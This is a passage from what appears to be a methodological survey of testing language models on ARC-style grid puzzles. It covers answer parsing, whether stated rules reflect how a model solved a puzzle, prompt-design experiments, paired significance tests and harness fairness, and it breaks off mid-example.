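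Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues later solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, using fairly small models without trained reasoning (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Each request asked for a single move, and the system repeated the request until one move led the others by a set number of votes. The contrast with Su and colleagues suggests that the long history of moves was part of the difficulty, and it shows how much a result can depend on the system around the model.

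Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and the token limit in the original test was too low for the largest towers. But the reruns don't support the claim that answer length alone caused the collapse at around eight disks. The reruns used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Lawsen's request for a program also changed what the test measured. Many textbooks contain the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi, and a model can recall it without being able to follow it for 255 moves. The same trade-off arises with ARC. Asking for a program avoids long answers, because a program that reverses every row of a grid is equally short for nine cells and for 900. But it tests only whether the model can state the rule, while asking for the output grid also tests whether the model can apply it.

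### Tolerant parsers

A tolerant parser is the easiest way to recover answers lost to formatting errors, and it is safe if its rules are fixed in advance. The *Grid-Bench* parser first tries to parse the whole reply, minus any code fence, and otherwise takes the last JSON object. If that object is incomplete, the answer fails even if the reply contains an earlier complete one, because that might be an abandoned draft. The parser never repairs values or uses the solution. The benchmark reports both strict and tolerant scores, so readers can see how much formatting errors lowered the score.

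Using the solution to pick the answer out of a reply would be a serious mistake. If a parser accepted any reply that contained a matching grid, a model that listed five candidate grids would get five attempts at the puzzle.

Loose extraction rules can pick up the wrong text. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) extracts numerical answers with a list of patterns that starts with "Final answer is" and ends with any number in the reply. The last pattern could pick up a number from the model's working, although a manual check found no such errors. The risk is greater on grid puzzles, because a model that reasons in its reply may quote the test input or a demonstration, which are also well-formed grids.

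### A second model as the reader

Some testers use another language model to extract the answer from the reply. Tam and colleagues compared this with a strict search for the phrase "The final answer is" on school word problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 43.7% with the strict search and 75.5% when GPT-4 Turbo extracted the answers from the same replies. GPT-4 Turbo's extractions matched people's 97.7% of the time.

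That agreement is for single numbers. A reader that extracts a number correctly may still miscopy a large grid.

The reader can also repair a wrong answer. Suppose a model writes "mirror each row" and then [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3]], which is missing a cell in the last row. The reader may well use the sentence to fill in the grid, and the model then gets credit for a cell it never wrote. The risk grows with the reader's ability, since the best current models can solve nearly all of these puzzles themselves. Withholding the puzzle from the reader helps, though the reply may still describe the rule. A program can also check that the digits of the extracted grid appear in the reply in the same order, which would catch the added cell.

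Testers can measure the reader's errors and correct for them. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as its reader. A human check gave a kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.94, but the reader still extracted some wrong values. The study therefore adjusts its scores with prediction-powered inference, a method that combines a large set of machine readings with a small set checked by people. In its simplest form:

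corrected score = reader's score on all replies + (human score − reader's score on the checked replies)

If the reader marks 62% of 1,000 replies correct, and on 100 checked replies it marks 64 correct and people mark 61, the corrected score is 62 + (61 − 64) = 59%. The correction removes the average error but doesn't show which unchecked replies the reader got wrong.

### Asking the model to convert its answer

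A conversion step gives the model another chance to answer, as the gains on Lee and colleagues' logic puzzles suggested. In the audit, adding "Final answer:" also produced a slightly higher average than the ordinary prompts. A program is better for a tester who wants only to read the original answer, because it can't attempt the puzzle again.

Meyerson and colleagues argue against repairing malformed replies. They suspect that a model that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too, so their system discards such replies and asks again. This makes sense when another reply is easy to get, but it isn't possible in a test that allows one attempt per puzzle. Dropping the malformed replies from the total in such a test would leave a sample weighted towards easier puzzles if formatting errors are more common on hard ones. Shojaee and colleagues kept only replies in the requested format,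 which may have affected their accuracy figures in this way.

Bad formatting is also an unreliable sign of bad reasoning on grids. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 59 puzzles in the ConceptARC rescoring, all of which it had answered correctly but in the wrong notation. They make up about a sixth of the puzzles it solved.

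## Whether the written rule shows how the puzzle was solved

A correct grid doesn't show how a model found it, so researchers such as Beger and colleagues also ask the model for the rule. A tester can check four things about the rule, and it can pass one check but fail another. The table gives an example of each kind of failure on the small mirror puzzle.

| Check | Example of a failure | How to check |
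|---|---|---|
| Does the rule fit the demonstrations? | "Turn the grid upside down" | Apply the rule to each demonstration |
| Is it the intended rule? | "Mirror the grid if it contains a 1 or a 2, otherwise copy it" | Compare it with the designer's rule |
| Does the answer follow from it? | "Mirror the grid", followed by an unchanged copy | Apply the rule to the test grid |
| Did it produce the answer? | The model settles on a grid, then writes a rule to match | Change the rule and see whether the answer changes |

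Software can do the first and third checks if the rule is a program. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark for abstraction and analogy, describes a solver that turns candidate rules into code so that software can check them, since rules in words are often ambiguous. Some rules are hard to code, though. Beger and colleagues collected rules in words, so people had to judge them.

### Three categories of rule

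The researchers labeled each rule "correct-intended" if it captured the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind, "correct-unintended" if it worked on the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't work on them. One team member labeled each rule, another checked the label, and the team discussed doubtful cases.

To test the method, four raters independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of raters agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average (kappa = 0.70), so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

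The table covers only correct answers, for puzzles given as text. The models ran at medium effort with Python. The people saw coloured grids.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

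About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear for the raters to classify. If those rules resembled the rest, the human share would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, so people probably relied on the intended ideas more often than o3, but the size of the difference isn't known.

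The human study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so it can't show how often people found the intended rule but drew the grid incorrectly. This kind of error matters a lot for the models.

### One puzzle and several rules

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was the intended one, while o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit every demonstration. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two.

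An invented example shows how Gemini's rule can fit a demonstration and still fail the test. Suppose a demonstration has three shapes of equal size, with colour 1 at the top, 8 in the middle and 2 at the bottom. Sorting by colour number gives 1, 2, 8, so the rule removes the top and bottom shapes, as it should. Now suppose the test grid has 6 at the top, 3 in the middle and 9 at the bottom. The rule removes 3 and 6, keeping the bottom shape instead of the middle one. Gemini's real rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid.

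A model can also write a wrong rule and still produce a correct grid. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster on the study by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows o3's answer to a puzzle with the same intended rule. o3 wrote that it would delete every coloured region touching the edge of the grid. This rule fails on two of the demonstrations, but o3's grid was correct.

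Some unintended rules also give correct answers on the test grids. One group of puzzles shows shapes stacked on top of each other, and the solver has to find the lowest one. For one of these puzzles, Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. This rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on all the test grids, so nobody could have detected it from scores. In this group, about 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, the highest share for any concept group.

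### The same puzzles as images

Without Python, all three models solved only about 5% of the puzzles when Beger and colleagues presented them as images.

| Model, medium effort | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

Python helped o3 most, probably because the model could run image-processing code to read the grids. It still scored only 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so the score may understate how many it understood. Gemini and Claude also stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct answer (23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% against 6.9% for Claude).

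The published percentages can be converted into numbers of puzzles, which show where o3 lost its points. Both settings include Python.

| o3's rule | Text: puzzles | Text: correct grids | Images: puzzles | Images: correct grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 (96%) | 192 | 98 (51%) |
| Unintended but fits | 137 | 76 (55%) | 89 | 27 (30%) |
| Wrong | 65 | 23 (35%) | 171 | 15 (9%) |
| Not classifiable | 3 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

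o3 found the intended rule less often with images, but the bigger change was in applying it. If it had applied the intended rule as reliably as it did with text, it would have drawn about 184 of those 192 grids correctly instead of 98. The raters found signs of misreading in 49.1% of o3's image answers, such as a wrong grid size, a slightly misplaced object or a colour translated into the wrong number.

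With images, o3 stated the intended rule 10.8 points more often than it got the grid right. This gap is the difference between the 94 puzzles where it stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong and the 42 where it got the grid right with another rule. With text, these numbers were 11 and 99, so grid accuracy overstated by about 18 points how often o3 had found the intended rule.

Accuracy on images therefore understates the models' ability to find rules, though perhaps by less than it appears. A short written rule can match the designers' idea but omit a detail the grid requires, such as an object's exact position. Some of the 94 failures may come from a vague idea of the rule rather than a misread picture.

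### When an unintended rule fits every demonstration

One can object that a rule isn't an error if it explains all the evidence, since the puzzle doesn't include the designer's intended rule and a few demonstrations rarely exclude every alternative.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) shows an ARC puzzle in which a red box turns blue when blue lines meet it. The demonstrations do not show whether the lines have to pass through the box or only touch it. The paper's system used one reading for its first guess and the other for its second.

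Even people who write programs for the puzzles generalise differently from the same demonstrations. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compares two published programs that generate new examples for the same ARC puzzle, in which the position of a grey cell decides the colour of its row. Both programs fit the demonstrations, but one keeps their three-by-three grids, while the other allows wider grids, splits each row into three regions and colours the row by the region that contains the grey cell.

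Beger and colleagues accept the point and don't count unintended rules as incorrect. They object to treating high scores on text grids as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, as others have done, because a model that sorts shapes by colour number can score highly without using them. They add that a model needs to share people's abstractions to generalise and explain itself in ways people understand.

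This is a good answer to claims about humanlike reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the models reason worse than people. No one has tested whether people who saw only the digits would take the same shortcuts, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. A rule about digits is also less strange for a model that receives digits than it looks to someone who sees colours. The success rates in the table also partly reflect the scoring, because the intended rule defines the right answer. o3 got 96% of its text grids right with the intended rule and 55% with an unintended one that fitted the examples.

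The argument is strongest where the unintended rule is also needlessly complicated, because ARC solvers are supposed to prefer simple rules. In one puzzle the solver only has to extract a repeating pattern, but o3 wrote a five-step procedure that found the smallest horizontal and vertical periods of the grid.

How often wrong answers seem to come from rules that fit the demonstrations depends heavily on how researchers look for such rules. When o3 was given text grids, 61 of its 117 wrong answers (52%) came with an unintended rule that fitted. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found far fewer such cases in ARC-AGI-1. They ignored stated rules and worked backwards from the wrong grids. A language model edited a program for the correct rule, and software kept the edits that reproduced the wrong grid exactly. This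 succeeded for about half of the wrong answers. Among these, rules that fitted every demonstration accounted for 1.7% of human errors and 6.7% of errors by the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

The method searches only for rules a few edits away from the correct one, so it would probably miss a rule like Gemini's. The puzzles and models differ too. Rules that fitted some demonstrations but not all were much more common in the results, making up 20.9% of the reproduced human errors and 40.0% of Qwen's. In one puzzle, many people recoloured the rightmost shape instead of the least common one, which works for the first two demonstrations but not the third.

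Testing each puzzle on more grids can expose some wrong rules. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. A failed grid doesn't always mean the model had the wrong rule, since a model that applied the right rule correctly 90% of the time would solve all ten grids for only 35% of puzzles.

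### Agreement between the rule and the grid

A model's written rule is useless as evidence of how it solved a puzzle if the rule has nothing to do with the grid it produced. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rule described the grid, even when the grid was wrong. When the puzzles were given as text, it did so in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. When they were given as images, the figures were 97.4%, 93.6% and 96.6%. These figures exclude answers with an unclear rule or an unreadable grid.

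The raters can't have required the grid to match the written rule exactly. With images, o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid for 94 of 480 puzzles, almost 20%. Applying the rule strictly would have produced the correct grid, so a strict rater would have marked these answers as disagreeing. Since the agreement rate was 97.4%, the raters must have accepted most of them as attempts to apply the stated rule, with mistakes in reading or drawing the grid. This is a sensible way to judge a picture task, but it makes the high agreement rate a weaker finding than it appears.

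A rule written as a program can be checked more strictly. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write a Python program for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle. In separate requests, the same models had to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair, or work out an input from its output. Among cases where the program solved the puzzle's own examples, it agreed with the model's answer to the separate request 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong.

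Most of the wrong answers contradicted a rule that the model could write down correctly. If the models had been following their own programs, those programs would have produced the same wrong answers. Because each request started afresh, the result shows that a model doesn't reliably use a rule it can state, but not that the rule and grid disagree within a single reply.

The stated rule also varies from one run to the next, so a single rule is evidence about one attempt, not about a fixed strategy. Beger and colleagues ran 48 text puzzles three times on each model. The overall share of rules in each category was stable, but the rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only about 55% of the puzzles. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) had Qwen3-8B announce its rule again from the same conversation, and the new rule matched the original 81.6% of the time.

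### Whether the text produced the answer

A model's written rule and its grid may agree because the model found the rule and used it to fill in the grid, or because it worked out the grid during its hidden reasoning and then wrote a rule that describes it. The JSON object would be the same in both cases, with the rule before the grid.

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 without built-in thinking solved 15.5% of 400 public puzzles when it wrote only the grid in JSON and 30.0% when a reasoning field came first. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite with older models in *The Curse of CoT*, so the effect depends on the model. Writing the reasoning helped DeepSeek V3.2, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reasons it wrote were the ones that led to the answer.

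Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a model's written reasoning has to make sense for its answer to be correct. They trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze, using the steps of a standard search algorithm as the written reasoning so that software could check each step. The models often gave a correct path after invalid steps. Models trained on reasoning swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the problem, did about as well as those trained on the correct reasoning, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. These models had half a billion parameters and learned a single task, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it is usual in large models.

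A more direct method is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On the mirror puzzle, a tester could change the rule to "flip the grid from top to bottom". A model that relied on the text would then write [[3, 3, 0], [3, 0, 0], [3, 0, 0]], while one that ignored it would still write [[0, 0, 3], [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 3]].

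With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on a broad knowledge exam and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration mattered much less than how hard the task was for the model. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the errors less often.

If this pattern holds for grids, the written rule would often have little effect on the answer to easy puzzles but would influence it on puzzles near the limit of a model's ability. Jia and Mu did not test grid puzzles, and they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind it. Their method is hard to apply to commercial reasoning models because a tester usually can't edit the hidden reasoning. If the tester changes only the visible rule, the model may already have chosen a grid.

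A model can also solve a problem without being able to state the rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models labelled examples that allowed only one rule, avoiding the ambiguity of ARC. The models often predicted new labels accurately but stated the rule badly, typically by including irrelevant features. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 59 of 100 small Sudoku puzzles but explained its solutions poorly. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), players who stated the hidden rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people. A poor explanation is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability in a model than in a person.

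Researchers can also examine an open model's internal states instead of relying on its explanation. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read a puzzle's demonstrations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar states, even when their rules and layouts differed. In the middle layers, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. These states evidently contain some information about the transformation before the model starts writing. It is still unknown whether the model uses that information to fill in the grid, because the researchers did not alter the states to see whether the answers changed.

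## Designing a test that separates the prompt from the ability

Many experiments on prompts changed several things at once. For example, the step-by-step prompt of Zheng and colleagues also required a longer JSON object, and the delayed format that Fan tested was also shorter. A tester with 120 puzzles, the size of an ARC-AGI-2 test set, can avoid this by varying each part of the prompt separately and planning the comparisons in advance.

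### Twelve prompts for the same puzzles

The test varies three parts of the prompt:

- The prompt either leaves the reasoning to the model or prescribes three numbered steps (describe the grids, state the rule, apply it).
- It either says nothing about restating the puzzle or tells the model to restate it first.
- It requests the grid alone in any notation, the rule and the grid under two plain headings, or a JSON object with a "rule" field followed by an "output" field.

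Combining the versions of the three parts in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 prompts. The version with plain headings is a prose control like Fan's. It has the same content as the JSON object, in the same order.

The model receives every puzzle with all 12 prompts, each in a fresh request, at the same reasoning level and with a token limit that leaves plenty of room for the largest grid. The tester should send the requests in random order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, warns that companies update their models without notice. If all the JSON requests went out a week after the others, an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of JSON.

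The model should be able to solve about half of the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Mini would suit the test well. A tester can choose easier or harder puzzles to reach that level, but should not pick the ones the model solved with the free-answer prompt. When anokas re-tested o1-mini on puzzles it had already solved, the model solved only 68% of them. Selecting puzzles this way would therefore produce a drop with JSON even if JSON did no harm.

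### Which comparison isolates what

Every reply gets a strict and a tolerant score. For free answers, the strict parser accepts only the notation used in the demonstrations. The comparisons below separate the three factors in the measured score: finding the rule, applying it, and writing a correct answer in a form the parser accepts.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Strict and tolerant scores for the same replies | Correct answers that the parser rejects |
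| JSON and plain headings, tolerant scores | The effect of the notation on solving the puzzle |
| Plain headings and grid alone, tolerant scores | The effect of having to state the rule |
| Numbered steps and free reasoning, tolerant scores | The effect of prescribing the stages |
| Restating and not restating, tolerant scores | The effect of the restatement |
| Share of replies with a correct rule | How often the model finds the rule |
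| Correct grids among puzzles whose rule the model found with both prompts | How well it applies the rule |

The two comparisons that concern the rule work only when the prompt tells the model to state one. The tester has to remove the JSON and headings before people or software judge the rules, so that the judges can't tell which prompt produced each rule. The last comparison covers only puzzles whose rule the model found with both prompts, so that harder puzzles whose rule it found with only one prompt don't distort the result.

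Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, estimate the tolerant score by dividing the strict score by the share of replies that follow the format. Suppose 102 of 120 replies are in valid JSON and 49 of those are correct. The strict score is 49/120 = 41%, and the estimate is 49/102 = 48%. The estimate is accurate only if the 18 malformed replies are correct as often as the others. If only three of them contain the right grid, the tolerant score is 52/120 = 43%. A second parser can easily find grids in text, so a tester has little reason to estimate the score.

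Testing every combination of the three parts also shows whether they affect each other. Suppose the model solves 60 puzzles with the plainest prompt, 59 with numbered steps, 58 with JSON and 47 with both. A tester who tried one change at a time would expect about 57 with both. The ten extra failures might occur because the long numbered reasoning reaches the token limit before the model finishes the JSON. The tester can check this in the log, which records where each reply stopped.

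### The paired test

Suppose the model solves 60 of the 120 puzzles with a free answer and 52 with JSON, both by the tolerant score. The eight-puzzle difference is 6.7 percentage points. The totals alone don't show how many puzzles changed:

| | Right with JSON | Wrong with JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a free answer | 46 | 14 |
| Wrong with a free answer | 6 | 54 |

The exact paired test, a version of the McNemar test, uses only the 20 puzzles whose result changed, of which the model lost 14 and gained 6 with JSON. If the format made no difference, each of the 20 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of six or fewer heads in 20 tosses is

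(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 + 38,760) / 2²⁰ = 60,460 / 1,048,576 = 5.8%

The test doubles this probability to p = 0.12, because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would be just as surprising. By the usual 5% standard, the drop does not yet show that JSON lowers the score, but it doesn't show that JSON is harmless either. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.5 to 13.9 points, so JSON might have no effect, or it might make the model lose more than a quarter of its correct answers.

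The same eight-puzzle drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many puzzles changed:

| Puzzles lost | Puzzles gained | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.27 |

A report that gives only the two totals, 50% and 43%, leaves out the information a reader needs to judge the difference. An unpaired test, which treats the scores as if they came from different puzzles, would give p = 0.30 here.

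Testers should also choose their comparisons before seeing the results. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs, and at the 5% level about three of those pairs would look significant even if all the prompts were equally good.

### More puzzles or more runs

If a larger test showed the same proportions, 180 puzzles would be enough to cross the 5% line, with 21 lost, 9 gained and p = 0.04. With 240 puzzles, p would be 0.02. But the proportions will not repeat exactly, so a tester who plans for 180 puzzles has only about an even chance of a clear result. For an 80% chance, the approximate number of puzzles is

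n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² / d²

where c is the share of puzzles whose result changes between the prompts and d is the drop in accuracy. With c = 20/120 and d = 8/120, this gives about 290. The exact test needs slightly more. The table keeps c the same and varies the size of the drop.

| True drop | Puzzles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 |
| 6.7 points | 290 |
| 5 points | 520 |
| 3 points | 1,450 |

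ConceptARC has 480 puzzles and ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public ones, which is enough to detect a drop of five points but not a drop of three. Companies may have trained their models on public puzzles. That matters less when comparing two prompts than when comparing two models, although a prompt can make less difference on puzzles that a model has memorised.

The other option is to run the same 120 puzzles several times. The tester should then average each puzzle's results over the runs and compare the 120 averages between formats. A puzzle that the model solves in four of five runs with a free answer and two of five with JSON contributes a difference of 0.4. Counting five runs as 600 separate puzzles would overstate the evidence. If the model always lost the same 14 puzzles and gained the same 6 with JSON, five runs would give 70 losses and 30 gains, and a test on those counts would give p = 0.00008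 even though no new puzzles had been tried.

Running each prompt more times averages out the luck in whether the model solves a puzzle on a given try, but it doesn't remove the variation that comes from JSON really hurting on some puzzles and helping on others. The table shows how many runs of each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.7-point drop that holds for similar new puzzles.

| Share of the variation between puzzles that lasts | Runs of each prompt on 120 puzzles |
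|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A quarter | 5 |
| Half | No number is enough |

A tester can find out which case applies by running the free-answer prompt twice. If the results on about 20 puzzles change between the two runs, the changes between free answers and JSON are probably mostly luck. Lee and colleagues lacked this control. The crossed design also provides some repeats, since each run compares JSON with plain headings four times on every puzzle, once for each combination of steps and restating.

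Six runs would be reasonable, giving 12 × 120 × 6 = 8,640 replies. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a cost of $1.88 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle for Claude Opus 4.6, so the test would cost about $16,000 with that model. The small systems in the annual competition cost 15 to 20 cents per puzzle, which would bring the total down to between $1,300 and $1,700. A tester interested only in JSON can keep the three answer formats and drop the other variations, which would cut either total to a quarter.

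### How much the wording matters

The tester still has to choose the wording of the 12 prompts, and another tester would choose differently. Estimates of how much the wording matters vary greatly from task to task.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested small open models with the instruction moved from next to the question to before the text to classify. All five main models did worse, by 6 to 47 points, on two single-sentence tasks, sorting news by topic and judging film reviews. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same move changed scores by between −6 and +4 points. ARC puzzles are much more like the long reasoning questions, so the position of the instruction may matter little for them, but no one has tried it on grids.

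At the other extreme, *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested whether models could write test cases for Python programs and found that rewording the prompt barely mattered. Over four wordings, GPT-4.1's main accuracy figure was 46.3% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and Gemma 3 12B's was 11.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7. Older models could be far less stable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of Llama-2-70B-chat in which the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

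Prompts with higher average scores also tend to be more stable, according to *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which covers 12,000 instructions in 11 styles each. This is partly because a prompt that averages 95% has little room to vary, so a prompt that is stable on easy puzzles may not be as stable on hard ones.

Prompt wording can even change which model ranks first. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. By choosing the prompts, the researchers could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompt. They recommend that benchmarks use several prompts. Because these were small models that don't write answers, the result is better evidence of how selective prompting can affect a close ranking than of how language models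 would perform on ARC.

The rating tutorial suggests six to ten paraphrases, so the tester can write six wordings of each of the 12 prompts and use a new one for each of the six runs, without collecting more replies. The wordings should differ by more than a word or two, since near-copies would show too little of the variation between wordings, but they must not change the task. For example, "Infer the rule" and "Infer the simplest rule" are different tasks. Making the model's sampling less random makes repeated runs agree more often, but it does not reduce the variation between wordings.

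### The same prompt for every model

A tester comparing models must decide whether to give them all the same prompt or give each the prompt that suits it best. ARC Prize uses the same prompt, under a policy of giving all test-takers, human and machine, the same procedure so that none benefits from extra information or strategy. When it announced its verification programme, it also noted that the scores companies report often can't be compared directly because they come from different prompts and puzzles.

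According to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every model gets the same short system prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how replies become actions. The aim is to measure the model rather than the human intelligence that went into preparing it for the test. People who take the test also arrive at the testing centre without instructions. ARC Prize also expects that a future general intelligence will not need task-specific outside help.

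ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. Neither game was among the three the researchers targeted, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but this example shows that they were unpredictable. That is still a good reason to keep them off the main leaderboard.

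OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that a shared test setup may suit some models better than others. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its objection is sound because the official harness made the model work out the game afresh at every move.

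ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. After testing GPT-6 Astra, whose scores differed widely between the two harnesses, ARC Prize started publishing both kinds of result. The static ARC puzzles need no memory between requests, so these settings wouldn't matter there, but a format that one company trained its models to write might matter.

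### The best prompt for each model

Searching for the best prompt gets closer to the limit of what a model can do, but costs more. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* describes a system that writes instructions for a puzzle, scores them on the demonstrations and revises the best ones. With Grok 4, the system reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle, while the survey reports 66.7% at $1.01 for Grok 4 alone. The whole system produced the 13-point gain, at about eight times the cost per puzzle.

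Searching for the best prompt can also produce apparent gains that are due to chance. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 120 puzzles with any of them. Each prompt's score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 58.5% on average. On new puzzles, that prompt will average 50%.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often the best-scoring prompt changes from one sample of questions to another. They gave 20 prompts to three small open models on school word problems and a broad knowledge exam, using five random samples of questions each time. Even with 200 questions per sample, the most frequent winner came first in only one to three of the five samples. For Mistral 7B on the exam, a different prompt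 won in each of the five samples. The overall rankings were steadier, because clearly bad prompts stayed at the bottom while the good ones changed places.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound, which is its average score minus a penalty for variation, instead of the highest average. Their results are mixed. In the most favourable case, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on unseen samples rose from 22.8% to 31.2%, but those figures varied by about 13 points between samples, and in several other cases the penalty lowered accuracy slightly. Picking the wrong one of the top prompts does little harm because they are nearly equal, but reporting the winning score as the model's ability does more harm.

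The usual way to avoid fitting a prompt to the test puzzles is to choose it on one set of puzzles and report its score on another. When ARC Prize verifies outside systems, it accepts a score only if the results on public and semi-private puzzles differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3 points on ARC-AGI-2. A large gap suggests that the developers fitted their system to the public puzzles.

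Testing on a separate set of puzzles doesn't show whether a prompt gives hints. A prompt that lists symmetry, rotation and colour mapping will help on new ARC puzzles too, because the designers used such ideas throughout. The score then partly reflects the tester's knowledge of ARC. A simple rule is that a prompt may explain the notation and the answer format but may not name any transformation.

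Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, tested 550 prompts on five models and found that prompts that work well for one model or dataset often do badly on another. This is a reason not to rely on a single prompt or on another model's best one. A fair search gives every model the same number of candidate prompts and the same practice puzzles. Ten candidates and 60 practice puzzles add 600 replies per model, a small addition to the 8,640.

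Government testing bodies recommend different rules for prompts depending on a test's purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It recommends always scoring all models in the same way. Prompts and settings should stay the same when testing whether a prompt works better, but may differ when testing what a model can do, because a poor prompt gives little evidence of ability. On ARC, publishing both scores takes little more work than publishing only the better one.

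### Task demands and small models

A fixed prompt can be especially unfair to weak models. Developmental psychologists have long argued that children fail some tests because of task demands, such as remembering the instructions, rather than because they lack the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

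One of their tasks is close to a small ARC puzzle. The model sees a matrix of digits with the last entry missing:

```
[5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7]
[8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2]
[1 2 2] [5 2 7] [
```

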